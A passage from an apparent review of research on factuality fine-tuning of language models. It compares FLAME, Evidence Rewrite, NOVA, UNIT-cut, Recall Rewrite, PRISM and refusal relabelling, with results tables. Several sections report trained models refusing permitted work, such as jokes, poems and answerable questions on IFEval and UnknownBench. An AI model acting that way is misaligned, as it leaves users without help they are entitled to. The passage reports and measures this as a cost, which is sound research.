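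With DPO, the difference was 18 points, but the two kinds of pair differ in more than what the model knows. When the model writes both biographies, they come from the same prompt, so the main systematic difference between them is accuracy. A biography written with Wikipedia also differs from the model's own in wording and choice of details, and DPO reinforces whatever distinguishes the preferred answers. The rejected biographies also contained many correct claims that the model knew, and training made those claims less likely. The model trained on the Wikipedia pairs made about 48 claims per biography, compared with 35 to 37 for the other trained models. It may have learned to add encyclopedic detail whether or not it knew any, as the argument about unknown facts predicts, but the experiment can't separate this from the effects of the other differences.

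### The full FLAME method

Biographies are all factual, but an assistant also has to write stories and give advice. Lin and colleagues therefore developed FLAME (factuality-aware alignment), a method for general instructions, and tested it on Llama 2 70B. They started from a standard two-stage recipe. The model first learns from 3,200 crowd-written answers from Open Assistant, which also supplied Becker and colleagues' training data. It then writes several answers to each of about 20,000 further instructions, grades them for helpfulness from 1 to 5, and learns by DPO to prefer the best to the worst.

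FLAME changes both stages:

1. A model trained on the human answers sorts the 3,200 instructions by whether they need factual knowledge from Wikipedia. It labels 1,013 as factual, including a request for a brief history of coffee, and 2,187 as other, including one for a story about a pig who goes to the moon.
2. For each factual instruction, the base model sees the five most similar instructions with their human answers, and then writes ten answers of its own. Before writing about coffee, for example, it might see answers about the history of Turkey and of Duke University's basketball team.
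3. SFT uses the model's own answers for the factual instructions and the human answers for the rest.
4. The fine-tuned model creates 18,603 helpfulness pairs, as in the standard recipe.
5. An automatic checker splits the answers to factual instructions into claims and looks for support in Wikipedia. The answers with the highest and lowest shares of correct claims form 4,211 factual pairs. The researchers discard a pair if the two answers differ by more than half a point in helpfulness.
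6. DPO draws equally from the two kinds of pair.

The checker in step 5 is not very reliable. Lin and colleagues ranked a set of answers by the number of errors the checker found and compared this with human annotators' ranking. The rank correlation was only 0.34, where 1 would be perfect agreement.

They tested each change separately and together. In the table, the win rate is how often GPT-4 Turbo preferred a model's answers to those of the standard recipe on 805 general instructions. The other columns are for the 183 biographies.

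| SFT answers to factual instructions | Preference pairs | FActScore | Correct claims | False claims | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | None | 44.7% | 21.1 | 26.8 | 27.1% |
| Model's own | None | 49.5% | 19.9 | 19.5 | 29.1% |
| Human (standard recipe) | Helpfulness | 42.3% | 24.6 | 35.0 | 50.0% |
| Model's own | Helpfulness | 46.3% | 24.0 | 28.7 | 50.4% |
| Human | Both | 44.9% | 23.7 | 30.3 | 51.7% |
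| Model's own (FLAME) | Both | 47.9% | 25.9 | 28.5 | 51.2% |

FLAME scored 5.6 points higher than the standard recipe. It made about one more correct claim per biography and 6.5 fewer false ones, and its answers were about as helpful. It also scored higher on two other, more varied sets of factual instructions: 48.7% versus 41.6% on a set taken from the general instructions, and 58.9% versus 52.9% on FAVA, a collection of 141 instructions from several sources.

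On biographies, most of the gain came from changing the SFT answers, which alone raised the standard recipe's score by 4.0 points. Adding only the factual pairs raised it by 2.6. On the other two sets, the factual pairs helped more, raising scores by about 3.5 points, compared with just over 2 for the SFT answers. Before any preference training, using the model's own answers instead of human ones raised the score on the first of these two sets by 2.8 points but made almost no difference on the second, FAVA (54.2%, compared with 54.4%). The evidence that a model's own answers are better for SFT therefore comes mainly from biographies.

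Even there, knowledge may not explain the whole difference. Lin and colleagues used ten of the model's own answers to each factual instruction but only one human answer, so the model saw more variety when it trained on its own answers. The model trained on human answers also wrote longer biographies, with about 48 claims instead of 39. Longer biographies tend to include more obscure details, which are harder to get right. A model also already gives its own answers a fairly high probability, so training on them should change its weights less and might disturb fewer stored facts.

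The method may work partly by making answers shorter. When asked about Marianne McAndrew, a little-known actress, the model trained with the standard recipe wrote a detailed biography with many errors, while the FLAME model wrote a short one. Both models wrote detailed and mostly correct biographies of Ji Sung, a well-known actor. This fits Kang and colleagues' finding that training answers affect how much detail a model gives about unfamiliar people.

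Sorting the instructions also helped. When Lin and colleagues mixed human answers with the model's own for every instruction, the SFT model was less helpful and scored slightly lower on biographies (48.4%, compared with 49.5% with sorting).

No version of the model scored higher on biographies than the base model with examples, which reached 53.1%. Lin and colleagues suggest that this may be an "alignment tax", a loss of accuracy that comes with learning to follow instructions. But the base model also wrote much shorter biographies, with 15.3 correct claims and 13.5 false ones, so FLAME's model gave more of both. On other tests, FLAME scored slightly lower than the standard recipe, with 69.1% against 69.3% on the MMLU exam and 58.2% against 59.3% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

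### The model's own errors

The main objection to this approach is that a model's answers include claims it doesn't know. When the base models wrote biographies of the test people, 60% of Llama 2 7B's claims and 47% of Llama 2 70B's were false. The biographies they wrote for training probably had similar error rates, since Lin and colleagues sampled the people for training and testing in the same way.

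Becker and colleagues point out that these errors have two sources. A model may make up a detail, like Maja Jager's opponent in the 2013 final in the earlier example, or it may state a false belief, like her birth in Copenhagen. Of these, only the made-up details would encourage guessing if the model were trained on them. Replacing the human answer with the model's own also removes from the training data any facts that the model knew but didn't happen to mention.

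Becker and colleagues tried FLAME's supervised step on Qwen3-4B-Base and found no benefit. They used GPT-4o mini to sort the Open Assistant prompts and had the base model answer the factual ones after seeing similar examples. On WildHalu, the resulting model had a FActScore of 74.4%, the same as a model trained on the human answers. On 500 biographies, it scored 33.4%, compared with 34.1% for the model trained on human answers. Refusals hardly affect these scores, because each model declined at most six requests in either test.

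Becker and colleagues may have got a different result from Lin and colleagues for several reasons. Qwen3-4B-Base is far smaller than Llama 2 70B and probably stores fewer facts, so more of its answers would be guesses. Becker and colleagues also used a learning rate ten times as high. They didn't test FLAME's preference stage, so their result isn't evidence against the full method.

The result fits their earlier finding that, for biographies, training on answers in which the model knew half the factual claims worked hardly better than training on answers in which it knew none. If many of the claims in Qwen's own answers were guesses, training on those answers instead of the human ones would probably not help much.

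### Checking the answers against Wikipedia

Becker and colleagues developed a method called Evidence Rewrite to remove errors from the model's own answers before training. Like FLAME, it keeps the human answers to prompts that don't need factual knowledge. For the others, it works as follows:

1. The base model writes an answer.
2. It then writes a longer, more detailed version, because the later steps will remove many claims.
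3. GPT-4o mini splits this version into atomic claims.
4. For each claim, a search program finds the five most relevant Wikipedia pages, divides them into short passages and picks the best five.
5. GPT-4o mini decides whether the passages support the claim.
6. GPT-4o mini writes a new answer from the supported claims, or a refusal if too little is left.

| Training answers | WildHalu FActScore | Biography FActScore | Supported claims in biographies | Share of biography claims supported |
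|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 74.4% | 34.1% | 5,061 | 36.0% |
| Model's own, unchecked | 74.4% | 33.4% | 5,066 | 34.0% |
| Evidence Rewrite without the longer version | 76.8% | 36.7% | 2,453 | 37.8% |
| Evidence Rewrite | 78.3% | 39.9% | 3,663 | 42.3% |

Checking the answers made the models more accurate but less informative. Compared with training on human answers, Evidence Rewrite reduced the number of unsupported claims in the biographies from about 9,000 to 5,000, but it also removed 28% of the supported ones. Without the longer version in step 2, the model lost more than half of its supported claims. The Evidence Rewrite model declined only six of the 500 biographies, so the gain in accuracy doesn't come from refusals.

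A claim that passes the check is true if the checker is right, but the model may not have known it. In the birthplace example, checking against Wikipedia would remove the base model's 370 wrong guesses but not its 30 lucky ones, so unknown facts would make up about 5% of the remaining answers instead of 40%. As with a lenient knowledge test, nearly all of the lucky guesses would be large cities, and the model would still learn to name one when it doesn't know the birthplace. The check also removes false beliefs like the one about Copenhagen, which makes the training data more accurate but isn't necessary if the aim is only to discourage guessing.

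Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes training an open-weight model on answers from its own earlier versions for questions it should answer from its own knowledge. The developers removed answers that the model had guessed.

### Selecting the claims a model believes

*The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* (2025) compares checking claims against Wikipedia with checking them against the model's own beliefs. The researchers used three models already trained as assistants: Mistral 7B Instruct, Gemma 7B Instruct and Llama 2 7B Chat. The training texts were biographies, plot summaries of books and films, and explanations of medical terms. Some came from Wikipedia articles, and the models wrote the others, with ten samples per subject.

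To find out which claims a model represented as true, the researchers trained a probe, like the one in *Inside-Out*, to estimate from the model's activations whether a claim is true. They trained it on labeled claims about a separate group of subjects.

Shorter texts tend to contain fewer errors, and the probe rejected more claims than the Wikipedia check did. To keep length from distorting the comparison, the researchers used the same number of claims about a given subject in every version. They then had Llama 3 8B Instruct combine the selected claims into a paragraph, or substituted a refusal if no claims remained. As a control, they made a version from randomly chosen claims in the models' own answers.

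The table shows the share of claims that Wikipedia supported when the trained models wrote biographies of new people.

| Training text | Mistral | Gemma | Llama 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 29.6% | 25.5% | 31.6% |
| Wikipedia, first claims in the article | 54.9% | 36.2% | 32.9% |
| Wikipedia, claims the probe accepted | 66.9% | 42.6% | None accepted |
| Model's own, random claims | 53.4% | 43.3% | 42.2% |
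| Model's own, claims supported by Wikipedia | 69.5% | 57.8% | 60.5% |
| Model's own, claims the probe accepted | 76.6% | 62.1% | 65.9% |

Training on a random selection of the model's claims is the fairest test of whether its own answers are better than human text, because the selection includes the model's errors. Across the three models and three subjects, random claims did better than Wikipedia text in six of nine cases and worse in three. Their advantage was largest for plots, at 13 to 25 points, while Wikipedia text worked better for medical terms with two of the three models. Selecting claims with the probe instead of at random added 9 to 28 points.

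Selecting claims with the probe worked better than selecting them with Wikipedia in all nine cases, by up to 8 points, even though the resulting training texts were less accurate. We would expect this if a claim's match with the model's memory matters more than its truth. If anything, the test favored the Wikipedia check, because the researchers used the same automatic checker to select those claims and to score the final models.

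However, the probe may also have favored vague claims. The researchers compared about 100 biography claims on which the two methods disagreed and found that the ones only the probe accepted tended to be less detailed. A model that learns to say "she was an athlete" instead of naming her sport will make fewer errors, and keeping the number of claims equal doesn't prevent this.

The gains over the original models also came with fewer correct claims and more declined requests. The original Mistral made 63 claims per biography and declined about 1% of requests. After training on its own claims selected by the probe, it made 10.5 claims and declined 29%. By a rough calculation, the number of correct claims per biography fell from about 19 to 8. The comparison among the trained models is more informative because their answers were of similar length. But those models had already gone through assistant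 training, so the comparison doesn't establish what would happen if a base model's answers replaced human ones from the start.

Some of what the models learned carried over to other subjects. Mistral reached 68.6% on biographies after training on its own plot summaries, selected by the probe, though it declined 45% of the requests. Plot summaries don't teach biographical facts, so the model had probably learned when to leave things out.

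Using the probe to select claims also improved the Wikipedia training texts. In the eight cases where the probe accepted at least one claim, models trained on the accepted claims did 6 to 30 points better than models trained on the first claims in each article. The researchers treated all the Wikipedia claims as true, so more accurate training text can't explain the gain. The probe may again have favored vaguer claims, but the result suggests that developers can keep human-written answers if they can identify and remove the claims the model doesn't know.

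## Does removing unknown claims from training answers help?

Human-written answers often combine facts a base model has learned with a few it hasn't. One answer in LIMA, a set of carefully chosen training examples, cites "(Klämbt, 2009)" to support the claim that glial cells in the brain migrate. A base model may have learned about glial cells, but it probably hasn't learned that reference. A developer could drop the example, cut the citation, or keep the text and make the model learn less from the doubtful words.

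### Dropping whole examples

Si, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Large Language Models to Follow Instructions and Hallucinate Less*, developed NOVA, a method that ranks training examples partly by how familiar they are to the base model and keeps only the top few percent. The base model first writes several answers to each prompt. A second model, trained to judge whether one text implies another, groups the answers that mean the same and finds the group that best matches the training answer. The score is

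familiarity = share of the model's answers in the matching group ÷ spread of all its answers

The spread is ½ log det(Σ) plus a constant, where Σ is the covariance matrix of the model's internal vectors for its answers. It is small when the model gives similar answers each time. Suppose the training answer gives Maja Jager's birthplace as Nørre Broby, but the model's answer is Copenhagen every time. The spread is small, but none of the model's answers match the training answer, so the familiarity is close to zero.

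NOVA also uses a reward model to rank the examples by quality, then averages the two rankings. Si and colleagues tested the rankings separately and together on Llama 3 8B, with training answers written by GPT-4. In the table, MT-Bench measures how well a model handles general requests.

| Training examples | Biography FActScore | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| All | 41.9% | 64.3 |
| Top 5% by quality | 43.7% | 65.2 |
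| Top 5% by quality and familiarity (NOVA) | 50.5% | 64.6 |
| Top 5% by familiarity | 55.6% | 48.6 |

The three selections are the same size, so familiarity itself affected accuracy. The NOVA model answered every request and made about 34 claims per biography, compared with 32 for the model trained on all the data, so it didn't become more accurate by saying less.

Some of NOVA's advantage over the full dataset may still come from training on less data. Three other methods that select examples without regard to what the model knows reached about 47% with 5% of the examples. Fewer examples mean fewer updates, and Gekhman and colleagues found that unknown facts did little harm early in training. The best comparison would be a model trained on a random 5% of the examples.

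Choosing training examples by familiarity alone produced the most accurate biographies but a much worse assistant. Si and colleagues attribute this to the familiarity score ignoring qualities such as the complexity of the instruction and the fluency of the answer. The score also works poorly for open-ended prompts. If someone asks for a story, the model writes a different one each time, so the example looks unfamiliar even though it requires no facts.

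*Knowledge Verification to Nip Hallucination in the Bud* (2024) describes knowledge consistent alignment, another way to check the training data before fine-tuning. It relies on GPT-3.5 to find mismatches between the data and the model's knowledge, and the paper lists this reliance as a limitation.

Dropping every answer that contains an unknown claim also discards many known claims. About two-thirds of the crowd-written answers that Becker and colleagues studied contained at least one unknown claim, but most of the claims in those answers were known.

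### Cutting out single claims

Wu, Ni and colleagues (2025) instead removed individual claims in *Balancing Truthfulness and Informativeness with Uncertainty-Aware Instruction Fine-Tuning*, a revised version of their earlier study. Their method, UNIT-cut, scores each claim in the training answers by claim-conditioned probability and deletes the most uncertain quarter. Another language model then rewrites the remaining claims as a fluent answer. In their example, UNIT-cut keeps the claims that Paris is the capital of France and has the Eiffel Tower, but deletes the claim that it has two million inhabitants. If every claim in an answer is uncertain, UNIT-cut replaces the answer with an apology.

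Wu and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 14B for three epochs on eight mixtures of human-written answers, with and without the uncertain claims. They tested the models on biographies and WildHalu. UNIT-cut raised the share of true claims in all 32 comparisons, by 2 to 21 points for Llama and 1 to 14 for Qwen.

Wu and colleagues had GPT-4o judge which of two answers was more informative, regardless of truth. They compared each model with one trained on LIMA and scored it by its share of wins plus half its share of ties. UNIT-cut lowered Llama's score in all 16 comparisons, by 6 to 18 points, so some of Llama's gain in accuracy probably comes from leaving out difficult details. Qwen's score rose in 11 of 16. They also tried keeping the uncertain claims and adding a note that lists them.

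Recall Rewrite, the method Becker and colleagues developed, removes claims that fail their recall test. The dark-matter answer mentioned earlier went through it as follows:

1. A volunteer had written two sentences. The first called dark matter a hypothetical form of matter that doesn't interact with the electromagnetic field. The second said it makes up about 85% of the matter in the universe, if it exists.
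2. GPT-5 mini split the answer into claims, eight of which called for factual knowledge.
3. In the recall test, at least eight of the base model's ten answers agreed with the volunteer on each of seven claims. On the 85% claim, none did.
4. GPT-5 mini rewrote the answer without that claim, which left only the first sentence.
5. Qwen3-4B-Base then learned from the one-sentence answer.

The rewriting step sometimes has to change more than one sentence. Another volunteer used the fact that groundhogs eat up to a pound of vegetation a day to estimate how much wood a woodchuck could chuck. The base model contradicted the figure every time, so GPT-5 mini replaced "one pound" with "a modest amount" in both that statement and the volunteer's conclusion.

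If too little is left, GPT-5 mini replaces the answer with "I cannot answer as I have insufficient information." This happened when a volunteer correctly identified a lyric from the Beatles song "Dear Prudence". The base model attributed the lyric to "Beautiful Day" by U2 in all ten answers, and removing the correct title left nothing useful in the volunteer's answer.

Most rewritten answers changed little. Among those that didn't become refusals, the median answer kept 97% of its length. But 302 of the 3,467 answers became refusals, and some of these were mistakes. In seven cases, the recall test had removed no claims. One was a logic puzzle about whether someone who has eaten no food today has eaten any pizza. In another 107 cases, the test had removed at most a quarter of the factual claims. Many of these answers contained code, such as a program that was replaced with a refusal because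 of one claim about how to number a sequence.

### The two methods on the same data

Becker and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base on the original human answers and on the versions produced by UNIT-cut and Recall Rewrite. They asked each model about 500 WildHalu subjects and for 500 biographies. The last column excludes refusals from the average.

| Training answers | Declined | Supported claims | Unsupported claims (approx.) | FActScore (refusals count as 100%) | FActScore without refusals |
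|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **WildHalu** | | | | | |
| Human | 2 | 8,059 | 2,500 | 74.4% | 74.3% |
| UNIT-cut | 0 | 8,111 | 1,900 | 79.4% | 79.4% |
| Recall Rewrite | 55 | 6,157 | 1,200 | 84.1% | 82.1% |
| **Biographies** | | | | | |
| Human | 4 | 5,061 | 9,000 | 34.1% | 33.6% |
| UNIT-cut | 3 | 5,043 | 6,100 | 43.1% | 42.8% |
| Recall Rewrite | 252 | 2,561 | 2,000 | 76.4% | 52.4% |

Recall Rewrite has the highest scores, but UNIT-cut has the better trade-off for a user who wants information. On biographies, UNIT-cut removed almost a third of the unsupported claims and hardly any of the supported ones. It also did better than Evidence Rewrite, which checks the model's own answers against Wikipedia. Becker and colleagues' results for UNIT-cut fit Wu and colleagues' finding that Qwen usually lost no informativeness. Llama did lose informativeness, which suggests that another base model might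 have done worse.

### How much of the gain comes from saying less?

The Recall Rewrite model declined about half of the biographies. If we take out those 252 perfect scores, its average for the remaining 248 people is

(500 × 76.4 − 252 × 100) ÷ 248 = 52.4%

Even this overstates the improvement, because the 248 people were easier. As noted earlier, the Recall Rewrite model mostly declined to describe people whom the model trained on human answers got badly wrong. For 224 of the 252 people, fewer than 40% of that model's claims were true. It did well on only one of them, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, with 39 true claims and 13 false ones. (WildHalu covers better-known subjects, and there the Recall Rewrite model made more unnecessary refusals. It declined to describe Lovenox, a drug for blood clots, although the other model had made 21 claims about it, all of them true.)

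From the claims each model made about the 248 people they both described, we can work out how much of the change on biographies came from refusals:

| What the Recall Rewrite model did | False claims avoided | True claims lost |
|---|---|---|
| Declined 252 requests | About 5,100 | About 1,400 |
| Said less about the other 248 people | About 1,900 | About 1,100 |

Refusals therefore account for nearly three-quarters of the reduction in false claims. They also cost fewer true claims for each false one avoided.

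For the people it did describe, the model was only somewhat selective about what to leave out. It made 12 fewer claims per biography, and 7.6 of those would have been false and 4.4 true. Leaving out 12 claims at random would have removed about 6.2 false claims and 5.8 true ones. Sometimes it left out all the false details. The model trained on human answers gave the wrong construction dates for the Brandenburg Gate and connected it with the Peace of Westphalia, among other errors. The Recall Rewrite model made 11 claims about the gate, all true.

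The number of refusals in the training data strongly affects the results. In a separate experiment, Becker and colleagues kept the same filter for claims but included only 100 refusals instead of 302. The number of biographies the model declined fell from 252 to 66, and its FActScore fell from 76.4% to 49.7%. On the biographies it did write, it averaged about 42%, almost the same as UNIT-cut, but it made only 2,989 supported claims, compared with UNIT-cut's 5,043. However, training refusals don't have this effect on their own. As described earlier, a model trained on 302 refusals alongside answers that were only half known declined just 13 biographies.

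Becker and colleagues repeated the main comparison with the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 base model. Recall Rewrite raised the model's biography score from 35.2% to 56.6%, but the model declined 120 requests instead of 3. Excluding refusals, the gain was about 8 points, close to UNIT-cut's 9 points on Qwen. Across these experiments, removing unknown claims makes biographies 8 or 9 points more accurate even when the model still answers most requests. Whether many correct claims are also lost depends on the method, and the larger gains come mostly from refusals.

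In both tests, the model describes a single named person or thing, so these figures don't show how it would explain the causes of a war or compare two treatments. The tests also reward vague answers, since "a modest amount" is easier to support than "one pound".

The automatic fact-checker can be misleading too. It tends to accept generic statements, such as that a singer has released several albums, even when the singer is invented. When asked about the Pokémon character Glaceon, the model trained on human answers and the Recall Rewrite model both made up most of their descriptions, but the checker marked 15 of the first model's claims as true and only 4 as false. For the Recall Rewrite model, which had invented a more detailed appearance, it marked 6 as true and 15 as false.

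### False refusals, other abilities and cost

Becker and colleagues tested the refusals directly on UnknownBench, which contains equal numbers of answerable and unanswerable questions. The unanswerable questions rest on a false premise, ask about an invented concept, or replace a noun in a real question with an invented word. In each cell, the first figure is the share of unanswerable questions the model declined, and the second is the share of answerable questions it declined, calculated from the published precision and recall.

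| Type of question | Human answers | UNIT-cut | Recall Rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|
| False premise | 57% / 12% | 59% / 17% | 64% / 23% |
| Invented concept | 44% / 12% | 38% / 14% | 66% / 27% |
| Replaced noun | 51% / 24% | 62% / 32% | 79% / 47% |

Recall Rewrite made the model decline many more questions, both those it should have declined and those it should have answered, but made it only slightly better at distinguishing the two. In the last row, the model declined almost half of the questions it should have answered. The share of questions it handled correctly fell by 2 points for false premises and rose by 4 and 3 points for the other two types.

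The model also declined some requests that need no facts. On IFEval, a test of following precise instructions, it refused 30 of 541 prompts, mostly for jokes, poems, riddles and similar writing. It probably learned this from faulty refusals in the training data, such as one to a request for a funny joke. Because of these 30 refusals, its IFEval score was 3 points lower than that of the model trained on human answers. On GSM8K, the school mathematics problems, it scored 2 points lower without refusing anything, which Becker and colleagues attribute to chance variation in training. Across four tests of general ability, which also covered programming and common misconceptions, it averaged 68.9%, compared with 68.5% for UNIT-cut and 69.8% for the model trained on human answers.

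Recall Rewrite cost $44 in GPT-5 mini fees, or about 1.3 cents per training answer, and more than half of that went to writing the questions. At the same rate, a million answers, about as many as Tülu 3 used, would cost around $13,000, and the base model would have to produce over 100 million short answers for the recall test. A developer would also need to repeat the process for each new base model, because base models differ in which facts they can recall. Becker and colleagues think large datasets will need a cheaper test. UNIT-cut is cheaper because it uses the probabilities the model assigns to the words of the training answer and needs no questions.

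### Learning less from doubtful words

Developers can also leave the training answers as they are and change the loss. Xu, Zheng and Song (2026), in *PRISM*, give each sentence a risk score between 0 and 1 according to how weakly supported its claims are. A sentence that relies on an earlier, riskier one takes on the higher score. PRISM then adds a penalty to the ordinary loss:

total loss = SFT loss + λ × average of [risk × −log(1 − p)]

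Here p is the probability the model gives to the next token of the training answer, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The average covers the tokens that state facts. The penalty grows with the model's confidence, so it limits confidence in risky claims.

The penalty applies only if the training token is the model's most likely token and would still be after its probability is cut in proportion to the risk. Suppose the training token has a probability of 80% and the second most likely token has 10%. A risk of 0.3 cuts the training token to 56%. The other tokens share the difference in proportion to their own probabilities, which raises the second token to 22%. The training token is still the most likely, so the penalty applies. With a risk of 0.7, the training token would fall to 24% and the second would rise to 38%, so there would be no penalty.

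Oddly, this rule doesn't penalize the riskiest claims, because at a risk of 1 the training token always loses its lead. It also doesn't penalize tokens that the model doesn't yet favor, as is often the case with facts it doesn't know. The ordinary loss still trains the model on those tokens at full strength. PRISM therefore does more to stop the model from becoming too sure of weakly supported facts than to keep unknown ones out of training.

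Xu and colleagues compared PRISM with ordinary SFT on three base models. The factual score is the average of three tests.

| Base model | Ordinary SFT | PRISM |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 74.0% | 74.5% |
| Qwen3 8B | 73.0% | 75.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 71.5% | 72.9% |

Average scores on general abilities also rose at least slightly for all three. The half-point factual gain for Qwen3 4B may be due to chance. When Xu and colleagues varied λ, the factual score moved between 73.7% and 74.5% without a steady trend.

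Two of these tests supply five retrieved passages with each question, and the third checks whether an answer agrees with a reference text, so they also don't measure what a model can recall. In the same comparison, Xu and colleagues' version of NOVA scored 4 points below ordinary SFT on Llama 3.1 8B. This doesn't contradict NOVA's better results on biographies, because those were written from memory.

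## Can a model learn to say when it does not know?

Removing unknown facts from training answers gives the model fewer guesses to imitate, but it doesn't show the model what to do instead of guessing. Microsoft's *Phi-4 Technical Report* (2024) describes a model that, without special training, almost never said it didn't know. When asked for the 297th highest-ranked tennis player, it would make up a plausible answer. Developers may therefore want to keep the questions a model can't answer and change the answers to "I don't know". This gives the model examples of declining to answer such questions, with no new facts to memorize.

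### Two early recipes

Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2023), in *R-Tuning*, asked a base model each training question once and labelled the question certain if the model's answer matched the correct one, and uncertain otherwise. They then changed the training answers in one of two ways. The main version keeps every correct answer but adds a follow-up question about whether the model is sure, which the model learns to answer with "I am sure" or "I am unsure". This still trains the model to state facts it doesn't know, but also to say that it is unsure of them. The replacement version swaps the answers to uncertain questions for phrases such as "It is not known".

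They tested the replacement version on ParaRel, a set of short factual questions in 31 subject areas. The models were trained on questions from 15 areas, then tested on new questions from those areas and on questions from the other 16. The table shows the results per 100 questions, calculated from the published accuracies and answer rates.

| Base model | Test areas | Ordinary SFT: right / wrong | Replacement: right / wrong / declined |
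|---|---|---|---|
| OpenLLaMA 3B | Same as in training | 61 / 39 | 37 / 8 / 55 |
| OpenLLaMA 3B | New | 39 / 61 | 18 / 23 / 59 |
| LLaMA 13B | Same as in training | 67 / 33 | 38 / 6 / 56 |
| LLaMA 13B | New | 42 / 58 | 23 / 7 / 70 |

In the areas it had trained on, the larger model gave about 28 fewer wrong answers but also about 28 fewer right ones. The tradeoff was better in new areas, where it gave 51 fewer wrong answers and 19 fewer right ones. In one example, the ordinary model gave music as the field of Lee Alvin DuBridge, a physicist, while the replacement model responded that it didn't know.

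Zhang and colleagues measured how well the model's confidence ranked its right answers above its wrong ones. On this measure, the main version beat ordinary SFT in 10 of 12 comparisons. They also tried sorting the questions without using correct answers, by asking the model each question ten times and labeling the half with the most varied answers as unsure. This did better than the original sorting in 8 of 12 comparisons.

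Yang, Chern and colleagues (2023), in *Alignment for Honesty*, started from a finished assistant, Llama 2 13B Chat. They sampled ten answers to each of 8,000 TriviaQA questions and used them in several ways:

- **Absolute:** If at least one of the ten answers is right, the model trains on one of its own right answers. Otherwise, it trains on an apology for not knowing.
- **Confidence:** The labels are the same, but each known answer starts with a statement of confidence, such as "I'm about 90% confident".
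- **Multisample:** The model trains on all ten answers, with an apology in place of each wrong one.

Suppose the model gets a question right once in ten tries. The Absolute method treats the question as known, while Multisample trains the model on one right answer and nine responses saying it does not know. Multisample should therefore make the model decline to answer more often than Absolute does.

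The table gives results for TriviaQA and for Non-AmbigQA, a question set from another source. "Known" questions are those the original model answered correctly, and "unknown" questions are those neither the original nor the new model got right.

| Method | TriviaQA: known declined | TriviaQA: unknown declined | Non-AmbigQA: known declined | Non-AmbigQA: unknown declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt that allows refusals, no training | 12.5% | 33.8% | 5.0% | 19.8% |
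| Absolute | 9.9% | 47.7% | 9.8% | 31.0% |
| Confidence, in words | 10.7% | 58.9% | 13.6% | 51.1% |
| Multisample | 15.9% | 67.7% | 24.4% | 64.7% |

On TriviaQA, the Absolute method declined more unknown questions and fewer known ones than the prompt did. The other methods declined more unknown questions than Absolute, but Multisample also declined the most known ones. On a separate set of general requests, such as summaries and creative writing, helpfulness hardly changed. GPT-4 rated the original model 8.62 out of 10, the Confidence model 8.61 and the Multisample model 8.56.

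Yang and colleagues also trained a model on correct answers to the unknown questions instead of apologies. On 1,000 easy questions that the original model had all answered correctly, this model got 87.7% right, compared with 95.9% for the Absolute model. This supports the view that training on unknown facts does harm and that replacing the answers with apologies avoids much of it. However, the correct answers came from TriviaQA, so they may also have differed in style from the model's own.

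### Right answers lost and wrong answers avoided

In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman and colleagues tried relabelling on PaLM 2-S, the base model from their main experiments. They took the dataset that was half known and half unknown and replaced every unknown answer with "I don't know". With early stopping, accuracy on the questions the model answered rose from 43.0% to 61.8%, but it answered only 58.7% of them. Out of 100 test questions, this means:

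| Label on unknown training questions | Length of training | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | Early stopping | 43.0 | 57.0 | 0 |
| "I don't know" | Early stopping | 36.3 | 22.4 | 41.3 |
| Correct answer | 50 epochs | 38.8 | 61.2 | 0 |
| "I don't know" | 50 epochs | 34.4 | 21.2 | 44.4 |

With early stopping, relabelling made the model lose about 7 right answers and avoid about 35 wrong ones. Declining the same number of questions at random would have lost about 18 right answers and avoided only 24 wrong ones.

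Relabelling also made long training less harmful. Between early stopping and epoch 50, the number of right answers fell by 4.2 with the correct labels and by 1.9 with "I don't know". Some of the 1.9 drop may come from extra refusals rather than forgetting. Gekhman and colleagues concluded that relabelling might be more promising than deleting unknown examples, because deletion also removes the chance to teach the model to express uncertainty.

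### How developers have used the idea

Meta cited this research in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), its report on the Llama 3 family. Its stated principle was that training after the base model should teach the model to "know what it knows" and not add knowledge. Meta created the training data with a "knowledge probe":

1. Take a passage from the pretraining data.
2. Have Llama 3 write a factual question about the passage.
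3. Sample several answers to the question from Llama 3.
4. Have Llama 3 grade whether each answer is correct, using the passage as the reference.
5. Have Llama 3 grade how informative each answer is.
6. If the answers are consistently informative but wrong, have Llama 3 write a refusal to use as the training answer.

The fifth step separates confident errors from vague replies, which are less likely to mislead. Meta also added a small set of labelled examples on sensitive topics where the pretraining text often contains contradictory or false statements. Its description of the method gives no figures for how much the probe helped.

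Because each question comes from the pretraining data, the model has seen the answer at least once. Some of the refusals may therefore concern facts it has stored but can't easily recall. Reasoning can help a model recall such facts, so teaching it to decline these questions could make it less likely to try.

Microsoft's method for Phi-4 also covers questions that nobody could answer. Microsoft ran the model several times on each of a set of trivia questions, and had GPT-4o turn each question into a plausible but impossible one. For example, "When did Amelia Earhart cross the Atlantic Ocean?" might become the same question about "Edgar Greenwood". SFT trained the model to give the correct answer to questions it usually got right, and to refuse impossible questions and those it usually got wrong. DPO trained it to prefer a correct answer to a refusal on questions it sometimes got right, and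 a refusal to a wrong answer on questions it sometimes got wrong. Questions with mixed results were used to train both preferences.

According to the *Phi-4 Technical Report*, a common way of scoring factual tests penalizes models for declining to answer when they don't know. The F1 score combines the share of all questions answered correctly with the share of attempts that are correct. For example, a model might answer every question and get 6% right and 94% wrong. If, after training, it gets 3% right and 3% wrong and declines the rest, its F1 score falls from 6% to about 5.7%, although it makes far fewer errors.

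Later reports from developers describe different choices. The *Phi-4-reasoning Technical Report* (2025) says that the model's SFT data covered only science and technical subjects, code and safety. It warns that the model can still give plausible but inaccurate or outdated information. Reflection AI's 2026 report, mentioned earlier, describes removing guessed answers from the training data.

Researchers still use relabelling. *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?* (2025) applies R-Tuning to models that receive retrieved documents, citing the method's wide use. *Ignorance Is Shared, Knowledge Is Private* (2026) lists several more recent methods that build on repeated-sampling tests like SliCK.

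### Marking doubt in long answers

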